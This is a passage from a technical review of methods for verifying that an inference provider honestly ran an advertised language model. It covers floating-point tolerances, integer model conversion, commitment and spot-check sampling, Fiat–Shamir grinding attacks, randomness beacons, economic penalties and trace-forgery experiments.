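For 5,120 inputs and weights of size 0.01, the limit is about $26s$. In practice, most of the errors cancel, so the typical error is about $0.2s$. A tolerance that never rejects an honest provider would therefore have to be more than a hundred times larger than the typical error.

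The provider can make the encoding error negligible by choosing a smaller step, since the field can hold very large numbers. A smaller step doesn't reduce floating-point noise, and worst-case bounds on that noise are far above typical errors. The verifier therefore has to set the tolerance by measuring honest runs, and accept that it will occasionally reject an honest run.

### Comparing exponents and mantissas

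Wang and colleagues compare the exponents and mantissas of many entries at once and accept a state if it meets four conditions. The table shows these conditions applied to two of the paper's experiments, each with 1,024 entries from Qwen2.5-7B. In one, a Mac and an Nvidia RTX 5090 both ran the original model. In the other, the RTX 5090 ran a copy with 4-bit weights, and the Mac checked it against the original.

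| Statistic | Accepted range | Original on both machines | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries whose exponents differ | Below 5% | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Share of these with a large mantissa difference | Above 75% | 77% | 58% |
| Entries with equal exponents: share with a small mantissa difference | Above 80% | 81% | 24% |
| Mean difference | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.019 |

The second condition requires a large difference between the mantissas because a tiny change can carry a number across a power of two. In BF16, 1.9921875 and 2 are adjacent values, but their exponents differ and their mantissas are at opposite ends of the range. If the exponents differ and the mantissas are close, the numbers differ by about a factor of two.

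The 4-bit copy fails all four conditions. The honest run passes them all, but two only narrowly. Of the paper's three other honest samples, one passes and two fail the rule as written, because too few of the entries whose exponents differed also had a large mantissa difference. In the sample of 64 entries, the share was two of three (67%). In the sample of 3,584 entries, only one exponent differed and its mantissa difference was small, so the share was 0%, although this sample was the closest match of all. The condition should probably not apply when so few exponents differ.

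With the limits in the table, Wang and colleagues found that the rule rejected 1.9% of honest runs and missed 0.15% of dishonest ones. Lowering the exponent limit from 5% to 2% cut the misses to 0.03% but raised false rejections to 5.2%. A false rejection rate of 1.9% is high for a network that fines providers who fail. VeriLLM lets these providers request a second check by a larger group.

The rule allows a certain proportion of entries to have the wrong exponent, up to 179 in a vector of 3,584 numbers. A provider could alter those entries substantially if it kept the other three statistics within their ranges.

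### An exact integer version of the model

Lim and Yong avoid floating-point noise by converting the model's weights and hidden states to integers, since integer addition gives the same result in any order. The computation to be proved is then that of the integer version, which they call the canonical model, instead of the original.

The conversion can damage the model. Their first converted version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, stored the residual stream with 12 bits per number and produced incoherent fragments of text. A second version kept about 24 bits in the stream and rounded to fewer bits only around operations that needed smaller numbers. This restored readable text, although the nominal precision of the linear layers stayed at 12 bits.

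The stream needs the extra bits because a few of its entries can be much larger than the rest. Suppose the largest is 1,000 and most are near 1. Twelve bits give 4,096 levels, which are about 0.5 apart if they cover the range from −1,000 to 1,000. With 24 bits, the levels are about 0.0001 apart. When Lim and Yong cut off the extreme values instead, the integer model almost never agreed with the original.

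They first compared the versions on 16 short prompts, giving each version the original model's text so far and asking for the next token. The 12-bit version chose the same token as the original 16% of the time, and the 24-bit version about 90%. They then ran a larger test on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the text into 655 windows of 512 tokens and compared the original FP32 model with the 24-bit integer model on 334,705 next-token predictions. They also tried choosing the integer scales with random tokens and with real text.

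| Measure | Original in FP32 | Integer model, scales from real text | Integer model, scales from random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice as the original | 100% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| First choice is the actual next token | 50.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Perplexity | 11.94 | 12.95 | 12.94 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The integer model's perplexity is only slightly higher than the original's, but the two models' top predictions differ at about 15% of positions.

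For a customer who was promised the original model, this difference is substantial. Hardware causes much smaller differences when the provider is honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when provider and verifier used the same seed, although they tested other models. In Lim and Yong's small test, only 31% of eight-token answers from the integer model were identical to the original's. A valid proof shows that the provider ran the integer model, not that the original would have given the same answer, so the provider would have to advertise the integer model as a separate product and publish how closely it follows the original. Lim and Yong have not measured how closely it does so for their 70-billion-weight model, or compared their integer version with common low-precision formats on the same text.

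The integer model was also not perfectly reproducible. When Lim and Yong ran it repeatedly on a GPU with the same input, 4 of 20 repetitions produced different tokens. They attribute this to floating-point operations remaining in the program but have not found which ones. Their proofs still accept a small range of results for the normalization steps.

### What a tolerance concedes

A provider can cheat without being caught if every change stays within the tolerance. Suppose the toy model's verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. If the provider uses a weight of 0.4005 instead of 0.4 in the second layer, it gets 14.005 instead of 14 and passes. Baser and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover such deviations.

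Small errors can also add up over many layers. If all seven layers have a weight of 0.4, each multiplies any earlier error by 1.4. A provider that adds 0.01 at every layer passes every check, but its final state is off by

$$0.01 \times (1 + 1.4 + 1.4^2 + \cdots + 1.4^6) \approx 0.24$$

This is 24 times the tolerance. Lim and Yong cite a result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations at each layer can steer the final output. Checking every layer against a tolerance therefore does not guarantee that the answer is close to the correct one. A provider who controls the errors could use them to choose between two tokens with similar scores.

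A more common temptation is to save money by using low-precision weights, and a rough calculation suggests that 8-bit weights could be hard to detect. Rounding a result to BF16 changes it by about 0.2% on average. If the largest weight is four times the typical one, storing the weights as evenly spaced 8-bit integers changes a weighted sum by about 0.9% of its typical size, and 4-bit integers change it by about 16%. The 4-bit error is easy to distinguish from normal rounding error, but the 8-bit error is only a few times larger than the error from one BF16 rounding, and a layer contains many roundings.

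A test that combines many entries can detect such a change more easily than a tolerance on each entry, because averaging reduces random noise but preserves a consistent shift. The thresholds must still suit the model and the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC, which uses a single threshold for all models, fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

Allowing several kinds of hardware makes the problem harder. Karvonen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B to test a method that compares tokens instead of hidden states. Accepting the normal variation between A100 and H200 GPUs made it harder to detect a provider that had raised the sampling temperature (the randomness in the choice of tokens) from 1.0 to 1.1. The method worked much better when both sides used the same H200 set-up. A client can therefore use a tighter tolerance if the provider has to name its GPU type and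 software version before the run.

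## Fixing the commitment first, then choosing the steps to challenge

The tolerance determines whether a checked step passes, but the client checks only a few steps of each run. The client catches a cheating provider only if at least one of those steps is wrong, so it must choose steps that the provider could not have predicted when making the commitment.

### The order of events

Lim and Yong describe the sequence an audit needs if the provider knows the rules and adapts to them. The auditor may be the client or someone acting for it.

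1. The auditor opens a session. Its identifier covers the model, the prompt, the claimed answer and the audit rules, such as the number of steps to check.
2. The provider sends its commitment, and an independent service records it. The service accepts only one commitment per session.
3. A fresh random value appears, which nobody could have known before.
4. Both sides compute the challenged steps from the commitment and the random value.
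5. The provider opens those steps before a deadline.
6. The auditor checks the openings and confirms that the service recorded the commitment before the random value appeared.

The user doesn't have to wait for the audit. In a simulated service, Lim and Yong returned the answers before producing the proofs.

To turn the random value into a list of steps, both sides hash it together with the commitment and a counter. They divide the hash by the number of candidate steps and use the remainder to pick one. They then increase the counter and repeat, skipping duplicates, until the sample is complete. Because the commitment is part of the input, two requests that use the same random value still get different samples.

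The provider has to keep the trace until the deadline, which takes about 210 MB of storage for a 512-token run of LLaMA2-13B with one state per layer. An honest provider that deletes the trace too early may be unable to recreate it exactly because of rounding differences. While the trace exists, the auditor can challenge more steps, up to all of them, under the same commitment.

### Why the commitment cannot supply its own randomness

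It would be simpler to derive the sample from a hash of the commitment, with no outside random value. This is the Fiat–Shamir method, which many proof systems use to replace a verifier's random questions. In *NanoZK*, which presents a system that proves each layer separately, Wang (2026) recommends this method for choosing the layers to check.

This method is unsafe for spot checks. The provider cannot predict the hash, but it can compute the sample before it sends anything. If the sample includes a wrong step, the provider changes a number in the false state, commits again and gets a new sample. It repeats this until the sample misses every wrong step, then publishes that commitment. Position binding doesn't prevent this, because the provider never changes a published commitment.

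Fiat–Shamir is safe in ordinary proof systems because a false proof has only about a $2^{-128}$ chance of passing per attempt, so repeated attempts don't help. But a false trace often has a better than even chance of passing a spot check.

Lim and Yong measured the attack on GPT-2, whose run they divide into 27 pieces. The verifier always checks the first and last pieces, which leaves 25 to sample from. The attacker invented one internal state, which made the pieces before and after it wrong, and then made new commitments until the sample missed both. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only had to commit to the false state again, not rerun the model.

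| Pieces sampled | Chance that one sample finds the cheat | Average attempts needed (200 trials) | Most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 36.7% | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 65.0% | 3.00 | 16 |

Even the longest search took about 0.2 seconds. A larger sample does little to stop the attack unless it includes every candidate. If one of 161 pieces is wrong and the sample includes 160, the provider would need 161 attempts on average, which would take less than three minutes at one second each.

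### Outside randomness and one recorded commitment

The client itself can supply the randomness by sending a random number after it receives the commitment. This is enough to convince the client, but a third party, such as a payment service, would need evidence that the number was sent after the commitment.

A public randomness beacon solves this problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses one to audit private datasets, whose owners might otherwise show only their best items. The beacon, drand, is a network of independent computers that jointly publish a random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose the value unless a set number of them collude.

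In the protocol, the owner includes the current beacon round number in its commitment, signs the commitment and sends it to several independent servers. The value the beacon publishes two rounds later, three to six seconds after signing, determines which steps to challenge. Each server records when the commitment arrived and rejects it if that value has already been published or is due within a second. A dishonest server could backdate a late commitment, so the auditor requires signed receipts from every server on a list agreed in advance, which prevents the fraud as long as at least one of them is honest.

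Fixing the round in advance also prevents servers from drawing different samples for the same commitment. When Karamuk and colleagues let each of three servers use the next round after the commitment reached it, a one-second spread in arrival times made the servers disagree in about a third of trials. With the round written into the commitment, the servers that accepted it always agreed.

A beacon doesn't stop a provider from registering several commitments before the random value appears and later showing only one that passes the audit. If an audit catches the cheating with probability $P$, a provider with $g$ such commitments escapes with probability $1 - P^g$. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor samples 100. The provider escapes 35% of the time with one commitment and 88% with five.

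Their servers therefore accept only one commitment under each name, and the auditor fixes the name beforehand. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers which commitment they hold instead of relying on what the owner forwards. For inference, the session identifier can be the name, as long as nobody can open several sessions for one request. Lim and Yong add that retries must stay tied to the original request and that the provider must not choose among past beacon rounds. Their software accepts an outside random value, but they have not built the service that records commitments and enforces these rules.

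### Refusing to answer

The provider learns the challenge before it opens anything, so whenever the sample includes a wrong step, it can claim that its server crashed. If the auditor then lets it start over, the provider can keep trying until a sample misses every wrong step, just as it could with repeated commitments.

Karamuk and colleagues count every selected item without an opening as a failure, and the whole audit fails if the owner abandons a draw. This rule can penalise honest owners. In one set of 140 trials with artificial delays of up to three seconds, 14 commitments did not reach all three servers in time. A later beacon round would give commitments more time to arrive but make the audit longer.

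Lim and Yong let the operator of the service set the penalty for refusal. It must be at least as high as the penalty for a wrong step, or a provider that cheated on a sampled step would always prefer to refuse.

### The chance of missing every wrong step

Suppose there are $M$ candidates, $b$ of them are wrong, and the auditor picks $s$ at random without repeats. There are $\binom{M}{s}$ possible samples, all equally likely, and $\binom{M-b}{s}$ of them contain only correct steps. The chance of missing every wrong step is therefore

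$$\frac{\binom{M-b}{s}}{\binom{M}{s}}$$

In the seven-layer toy model with one wrong layer, a sample of two layers misses it in $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ of $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ cases, or 71% of the time. In general, sampling $s$ of $M$ steps finds a single wrong step with probability $s/M$.

In Lim and Yong's 70-billion-weight run, the auditor always checks two of the 163 pieces and samples three of the other 161. If one of those 161 is wrong, the auditor finds it with probability $3/161 = 1.86\%$. Checking the two fixed pieces doesn't improve these odds, because the provider knows which they are and can compute them correctly.

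The next table applies the formula to larger numbers of wrong pieces, assuming that the check recognises every wrong piece it examines.

| Wrong pieces among 161 | Found with 3 samples | Found with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.999% |

Three samples are usually enough to catch a provider that uses the wrong weights in half of the model. To find a single wrong piece with 95% probability, the auditor would have to check 153 of the 161. A stronger proof for each piece would not help if the auditor never checks the wrong one. Some full proof systems use an error-correcting code, which spreads a single error over many positions so that a small sample can find it. Lim and Yong commit to the trace without such a code.

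A provider that repeats a cheat in many requests is more likely to be caught. If each of $k$ independent audits finds the cheat with probability $p$, at least one finds it with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 3/161$, it takes 37 audits to reach an even chance of detection and 160 to reach 95%. When a hospital receives a single falsified diagnosis report, only one audit can catch it, so the chance of detection is just $3/161$, or about 1.9%.

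When requests share a proof, the auditor makes a single random selection of pieces to challenge for all of them. Lim and Yong combine twelve requests, so each piece of the computation covers all twelve. If the provider tampers with the same piece for every request, the auditor has a 1.9% chance of detecting it, compared with 20% if the twelve requests were audited separately.

### When only a few entries are wrong

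Lim and Yong's proofs cover every entry of a selected piece. Baser and colleagues recompute only a few entries of each selected layer, so they can pick the right layer and still miss the error. Let $p$ be the probability that they select a particular wrong layer, $\rho$ the fraction of its entries that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and $k$ the number of entries they check. Each checked entry is correct with probability $1-\rho$, so all $k$ are correct with probability $(1-\rho)^k$. The probability of accepting the run is then at most

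$$1 - p\,[1-(1-\rho)^k]$$

plus a negligible term for breaking the commitment. With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 5$, the result depends heavily on $\rho$:

| Fraction of wrong entries, $\rho$ | All five checked entries are correct | Limit on acceptance | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.001 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the second case, the verifier would have to check 693 entries in the selected layer to have a 50% chance of finding a wrong one. However many it checks, its guaranteed chance of detecting an error cannot exceed 20%, the chance of selecting the layer that contains the wrong entries.

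Cheating to save money usually changes most entries of a layer, although changes within the tolerance don't count towards $\rho$. Changing an answer can require altering far fewer entries. The scores for the next token come from the vector at the last position, which makes up 1/512 of a layer's entries in a 512-token run. If the provider alters only this vector in one layer and computes the later layers correctly, the guaranteed probability of detection is 0.19%. Sampling the last position more often would help, but the bound assumes that all entries are equally likely to be checked.

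The bound covers one wrong layer at a time, so the chance of detection can be higher when several are wrong. It also assumes that verifiers are honest. When several verifiers divide up the layers, a layer given to a dishonest verifier counts as unselected.

### Choosing layers by importance

Uniform sampling gives every layer the same chance of selection, although errors in some layers affect the output more than errors in others. Baser and colleagues estimate this influence from the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, they compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which show how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. They then measure how slowly the largest eigenvalues fall off. With eigenvalues sorted from $\Lambda_1$ (the largest) downwards, the estimate from the top $\chi$ of them is

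$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{\chi}{\sum_{r=1}^{\chi} \ln(\Lambda_r/\Lambda_{\chi+1})}$$

If the top three eigenvalues are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, $\hat\alpha$ is 1.72. If the top three are 2, 1.6 and 1.3 and the next is still 1, it is 3.10. A low value indicates a heavy tail, meaning that a few directions dominate. Research on pruning, which removes unimportant weights, found that layers with heavy tails are more important. Baser and colleagues rescale the values so that the lowest $\hat\alpha$ scores 1 and the highest scores 0, then multiply each score by the layer's share of the model's weights.

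The scores determine how to divide the work among several verifiers. Each verifier has a budget and can check one unbroken interval of layers, and the intervals must not overlap. The aim is to cover the highest total score. Let $D(k,i)$ be the best total for the first $k$ verifiers on the first $i$ layers, and let $\nu_j$ be the score of layer $j$. Either verifier $k$'s interval ends at layer $i$, or it does not:

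$$D(k,i) = \max\Big\{D(k,i-1),\ \max_s\,[\nu_s + \cdots + \nu_i + D(k-1,s-1)]\Big\}$$

Here $s$ ranges over the starting layers that verifier $k$'s budget allows. The calculation is fast but, contrary to the paper's proof, it is guaranteed to find the best division only if all budgets are equal, because it always places the verifiers along the network in their listed order. For example, suppose four layers have scores 5, 0, 4 and 4, the first verifier can check two layers, and the second can check one. The best plan assigns layers 3 and 4 to the first verifier and layer 1 to the second, for a total of 13, but the formula gives only 9.

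Baser and colleagues tested the scores by running 1,000 attacks per model. Each attack added noise to a random half of the layers, and they kept only the attacks that changed the output. Their selection covered up to 75% more of the attacked layers than selections made with other scoring rules. This is hard to interpret, because any fixed selection of the same size should cover about the same share of randomly chosen layers. The advantage must come from discarding the unsuccessful attacks or from the rules selecting different numbers of layers.

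In another experiment, each verifier could check 1% of the layers. Covering 80% of the attacked layers took 21 verifiers for OPT-125M, a small language model, and 36 for LLaMA2-70B. These figures cannot describe attacks on half of the layers, because 21 verifiers can check at most 21% of all layers, which would be at most 42% of the attacked ones. The paper does not describe a different set of attacks for this experiment.

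Wang ranks layers by Fisher information, a measure of how much the model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. Checking the top half of the layers covered 62% to 86% of the total sensitivity in three models, on average 9.6 percentage points more than checking a random half. This probably understates the advantage. A random half covers 50% on average, but Wang's covered 79.3% in TinyLlama, which suggests a lucky draw.

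Wang points out that this method requires either keeping the selection rule secret from the provider or accepting that some cheating will go undetected. Secrecy is hard to maintain because the provider has the weights and can calculate the scores itself.

### A provider that knows the selection rule

If the verifier always checks the same high-scoring layers, a provider can cheat freely in all the others. Baser and colleagues therefore propose a mixed policy. After receiving the root, the verifier uses the fixed selection with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise picks at random from all the divisions of work that the budgets allow. If the random choice covers each layer with probability at least $c$, the mixed policy checks every layer with probability at least

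$$(1-\gamma)\,c$$

This minimum holds even if the provider knows the scores, the budgets and $\gamma$. It is above zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and each layer fits within at least one verifier's budget.

The minimum can be very low. Suppose one verifier can check up to two neighbouring layers out of 80 and picks with equal probability from its 160 options: 80 single layers, 79 pairs and no layer at all. The first and last layers each appear in two options, so $c = 2/160 = 1.25\%$, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ the guarantee drops to 0.6%. Picking at random among the 40 separate pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) would double $c$ to 2.5% while still checking at most two layers. The proof also covers this choice because it works for any random rule.

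Baser and colleagues tested the policy against a provider that knows it. This provider attacks the most influential layers under uniform choice and layers outside the selection under fixed choice.

| Probability of fixed selection, $\gamma$ | Missed attacks | Missed attacks that changed the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform choice) | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| 0.25 | 22.86% | 6.80% |
| 0.5 | 35.12% | 5.38% |
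| 0.75 | 62.70% | 4.16% |
| 1 (fixed choice) | 100% | 3.98% |

Both columns are percentages of all attempted attacks. Fixed choice misses every attack but has the fewest harmful misses, because changes outside the selected layers rarely affected the output in this test.

The 3.98% figure is a poor measure of safety against a determined provider. It can privately try different changes before committing, and at this rate it would need about 25 attempts on average to find one that alters the output. The verifier would see none of these attempts. A provider that wants to save money doesn't need to alter the output and could use cheaper weights in every unselected layer. Baser and colleagues say their results apply to this type of attack and do not guarantee protection against every provider that adapts to the policy.

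### Making cheating unprofitable

Even a low detection rate can deter a provider if the penalty is high enough. Suppose that cheating on a request saves the provider $g$, the client audits a fraction $a$ of requests, each audit finds the cheat with probability $p$, and the penalty is $F$. The expected penalty is $apF$, so a provider that cares only about average profit has no reason to cheat if

$$g < a\,p\,F$$

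To deter a provider from cheating on one piece of Lim and Yong's 70-billion-weight model, the penalty must be more than 53.7 times the saving if the client audits every request, and more than 537 times if it audits one in ten. For a saving of one cent, the penalty would have to exceed 53.7 cents or $5.37, respectively. If twelve requests share a proof, the provider can save twelve times as much while facing only one draw, so the penalty must also be twelve times higher.

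The condition is slightly easier to meet if a caught provider also loses its gain, for instance because the client withholds payment. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing model fine-tuning, calculates that the penalty must then exceed $(1-P)/P$ times the gain, where $P$ is the overall chance of detection. With ten of 200 steps checked, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain if one step is wrong, 3.38 times if five are wrong, and 1.45 times if ten are wrong.

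The inequality also suggests that, for a fixed penalty, the chance of checking a layer should be proportional to what the provider could gain by cheating there, rather than to the layer's spectral score. Spectral scores estimate a layer's influence on the output, which may be unrelated to the money saved by computing that layer cheaply.

High penalties hurt honest providers if the check sometimes rejects correct runs. With VeriLLM's false rejection rate of 1.9% and a penalty of 54 cents, an honest provider would lose an average of about one cent per audited answer, as much as the cheat would save.

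Penalties also need someone who can collect them, usually from a deposit the provider makes in advance. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) argues that networks that audit by sampling must rely heavily on reputation, because the required deposit will often be too large to be practical. The risk of losing future customers can deter routine cheating, but it is a weaker deterrent when one falsified answer is worth more than the future business.

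## Checking a challenged step by recomputing part of it

The verifier can check an opened value by recomputing it from the model's weights and the state before it. The work required depends on what the provider committed to, because computing a single entry may require a few thousand numbers or millions.

### One entry in TensorCommitments

Baser and colleagues check a challenged entry in three steps.

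1. The provider opens the challenged entry $y$. It also sends the inputs that the entry depends on, written as a polynomial $\tilde f$.
2. The verifier picks a random point, and the provider opens the commitment to the earlier state there. The opened value must equal $\tilde f$ at that point.
3. The verifier evaluates $\tilde f$ at the positions that hold data, which gives the inputs. It recomputes the entry from them with the model's weights and accepts $y$ if the difference is within the tolerance.

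The two-by-two tensor from the section on constant-size openings can serve as the earlier state, with one row per token. Its polynomial is $f(X, Y) = 1 + 2X + 3Y + 4XY$, and the second token's row, at $X = 1$, holds 3 and 10. Suppose the model computes an entry of the next state as twice the first number plus the second, which gives 16. The provider opens that entry as 16 and sends $\tilde f(Y) = 3 + 7Y$ for the row. The verifier picks $Y = 5$ and finds that $\tilde f(5)$ and the opening of the commitment at $(1, 5)$ are both 38. It then computes the inputs, $\tilde f(0) = 3$ and $\tilde f(1) = 10$, and uses them to recompute the entry, which is again 16.

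A provider that had recorded 19 instead would need false inputs, such as 3 and 13, and the second step would expose them.

### The Schwartz–Zippel lemma

The second step relies on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma from the section on commitment schemes. By this lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree $D$ over a field with $p$ elements is zero at a random point with probability at most $D/p$. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any term. The check applies the lemma to the difference between the polynomial the provider sent and the committed one.

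With one variable, the lemma is the fact that a polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros. With two variables, let $X^k$ be the highest power of $X$ in the polynomial. Its coefficient is a polynomial in $Y$ of degree at most $D - k$, so a random $Y$ makes it zero with probability at most $(D-k)/p$. If the coefficient is not zero, fixing $Y$ leaves a polynomial of degree $k$ in $X$, and a random $X$ is one of its zeros with probability at most $k/p$. The two bounds add up to $D/p$, and the same argument extends to more variables.

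The polynomial $XY$ comes close to this limit. Modulo 101, it is zero when $X$ or $Y$ is zero, which happens at 201 of the 10,201 points, or 1.97%. The lemma's limit is $2/101$, or 1.98%.

For a full state of LLaMA2-13B with 512 tokens and 5,120 numbers per token, the degree is at most $511 + 5{,}119 = 5{,}630$. The field has more than $2^{254}$ elements, so false inputs pass with probability below $2^{-241}$.

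### What one entry costs for LLaMA2-13B

The coefficients of $\tilde f$ are field elements of 32 bytes each. If an entry depends on one token's vector, the provider has to send $5{,}120 \times 32$ bytes, about 164 kB. If the entry depends on all 512 tokens, as it can in attention, the provider has to send about 84 MB. The 880 bytes that Baser and colleagues report for each inference do not include this data.

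The provider could reduce the data it sends from 84 MB to between 5 and 10 MB by replacing the coefficients with the encoded hidden states, which can be integers of two to four bytes. The verifier can evaluate the polynomial at the random point directly from these values, using a formula that Baser and colleagues give in an appendix.

The amount of recomputation depends on which states the provider commits. Baser and colleagues commit only the residual stream after each layer, so a single entry depends on a whole attention block and most of a feed-forward block. The table shows the work needed to recompute one entry at the last of 512 tokens, calculated with the model's feed-forward width of 13,824 and two bytes per weight.

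| Committed states | Entry checked | Inputs, as coefficients | Multiplications | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of each layer | Layer output | 84 MB | 27 billion | 493 MB |
| Also the state between attention and feed-forward | Feed-forward output | 164 kB | 142 million | 283 MB |
| Every intermediate tensor | One entry of a projection | 164 kB | 5,120 | 10 kB |

Most of the 27 billion multiplications compute the keys and values, two vectors that attention needs for every earlier token. The verifier must compute these even to check only one entry of the output, because the feed-forward block needs the complete vector that attention produces.

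Baser and colleagues report that the arithmetic check takes 8.99 ms on a client without a GPU. That time is plausible for a feed-forward output or for an entry at one of the first few tokens, but checking a layer output at a late token that quickly would require three trillion multiplications per second. Just evaluating the 84 MB polynomial at the random point takes one field multiplication for each of its 2.6 million coefficients. Finishing in 8.99 ms would allow 3.4 nanoseconds per multiplication, several times less than a single processor core needs. Downloading 84 MB over a 100-megabit connection would also take almost seven seconds. Baser and colleagues do not state which entries the figure covers, or how many.

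The verifier also needs the weights. In Baser and colleagues' design, it stores the whole model, which takes 26 GB for LLaMA2-13B. A hospital workstation can store that much, but a phone usually cannot. If the verifier doesn't store the model, the provider has to send the relevant weights with proofs that they belong to the advertised model. This is practical for the 10 kB in the last row of the table but not for the 493 MB in the first.

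### A random path from output to input

Anchuri and colleagues commit to far more of the run, so that the verifier can check one neuron at a time. The activation of neuron $j$ is

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the neurons that feed into it (its parents), $w_{ij}$ are the weights and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The verifier needs only the parents' activations, which the provider opens from the trace, and the weights, which it opens from the public commitment to the model.

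The obvious test would pick random neurons from the whole network. Anchuri and colleagues found that this works poorly, because the traces of two models typically differ clearly only in the late layers. A neuron from an early layer is likely to pass even if the answer is wrong. They therefore check a connected path:

1. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer and recomputes it from all its parents.
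2. It picks one of these parents at random and recomputes that neuron from its own parents.
3. It continues in this way until it reaches the input, which the client knows.

Every path includes one neuron from each layer, so it always covers the late layers. It also connects the answer to the client's actual prompt.

For Llama-2-7B with 64 tokens, the provider commits to 192 tensors, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. Committing to them took 5.8 ms on a computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card. The proof for one path is about 3.4 MB, half of it for weights, and the client needs 12.44 ms to check it.

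This size seems too small for attention. The activations account for 3.14 MB before compression, which is exactly one row of four-byte numbers per tensor. One row is enough for steps that process each token separately, but attention also needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens. Each leaf of the hash tree is a whole row, so opening the keys and values of all 64 tokens in all 32 layers would add about 67 MB.

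### What trace separation assumes

The argument for the path test rests on an assumption called trace separation. It says that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same query, their traces also differ by at least some minimum distance, except with a small probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. The test must also be able to notice traces that far apart, except with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$. Anchuri and colleagues prove that a substitute model then passes with probability at most

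$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

Both numbers have to come from experiments, as there is no theorem that guarantees trace separation for real networks.

The resulting guarantee, other-model soundness, is weaker than the usual one. It covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's true trace. It doesn't cover a provider that runs a different model and then forges a trace to match the advertised weights, or one that invents both the answer and the trace, which full soundness would cover.

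Checking random paths does not give full soundness, because a provider can change one neuron in a layer of $N$ neurons and compute everything after it correctly. Only that neuron is then inconsistent with its parents, and a random path includes it with probability $1/N$. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, this is 0.024%. The verifier would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of detecting the change, which is almost 10 GB of proofs at 3.4 MB per proof.

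The output layer is even wider, with one neuron for each of Llama-2's 32,000 possible tokens. A provider could choose the next token by raising its score, and a path would have only a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at that neuron. Starting every path at the token the client received would prevent this trick, but not a change one layer further down.

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge the $1/N$ limit and leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. Their argument that classifiers with only two possible answers already have full soundness, because a cheating provider can only flip the answer, does not hold. Having two possible answers does not restrict how the provider can forge the trace, and changing one neuron by a large enough amount may flip the answer.

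### Experiments with substitute models

Anchuri and colleagues tested trace separation on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, and on Llama-2-7B. In the first experiment, one classifier distinguished dogs from cats and the other distinguished dogs from squirrels. The experiment tested whether their traces differed even on dog pictures that both classified correctly. In the second, both classifiers distinguished dogs from cats but were trained on different dog pictures. The third used dog breeds, with the Scottish Deerhound as the shared class.

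The Llama-2-7B comparison was between the chat version and the base version from which Meta fine-tuned it. Their weights differ by only about 5% on average.

| Models compared | Test data | Lowest separation | Median separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cats; dogs or squirrels | 3,522 images, 50 paths each | 0.070 | not given |
| Dogs or cats, different dog pictures | 2,509 images | 0.081 | 0.293 |
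| Two pairs of dog breeds | 26 images, 250 paths each | 0.089 | 0.235 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat and base | 25 token sequences | 0.013 | 0.105 |

The values for the classifiers are averages over a path. For Llama-2-7B, the average separation grew from 0.013 in the first of the 32 layers to 0.267 in the last. The classifiers' first layer also showed almost no difference, which supports the decision to check late layers every time.

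These numbers do not directly measure whether the path test rejects a trace. The separation value takes the inputs to a layer from both traces, applies the advertised weights to each, and compares the results. The path test compares the provider's recorded activation with a recomputation from the provider's own inputs. In the toy model from the first section, if the provider records $x_3 = 15$ instead of 14 and continues correctly, the third layer has a large separation value because its input is wrong, but passes the path test.

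A substitute model with different weights in every layer will usually fail the path test as well, and Anchuri and colleagues write that the test always detected substitutes with very different behaviour. But their reported values do not show how far such a model falls outside the tolerance. They also lack a comparison with two honest runs on different hardware, which would show how large the tolerance has to be. Anchuri and colleagues recommend measuring five to ten substitute models and using the worst result, but their Llama-2 experiment has only one. That one was not a quantized copy, which is probably the most tempting substitute for a provider.

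### Attempts to forge a trace

A provider that knows the advertised weights could try to construct a trace that fits both those weights and a false answer. Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

The first attack used gradient descent, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. The attacker looked for a different input that would make the network produce the desired output. On a tiny three-layer network that classifies irises from four measurements, no attempt came within 0.001 of the true activations in all layers. On Llama-2-7B, the attacker made 30 attempts per prompt and evaluated about 3.5 million paths, and the lowest separation was 0.373.

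The second attack, again on the small network, started from the desired output and inverted the layers one by one. Of 120 samples, none matched in all layers at a tolerance of 0.001, about 12% did at 0.01, and 73% at 0.1.

In the third, the attacker swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens in Llama-2-7B's output, then adjusted the numbers entering the first layer until the model produced the swapped scores. The resulting activations were much closer to the true ones, with a lowest separation of 0.031 and an average of 0.041.

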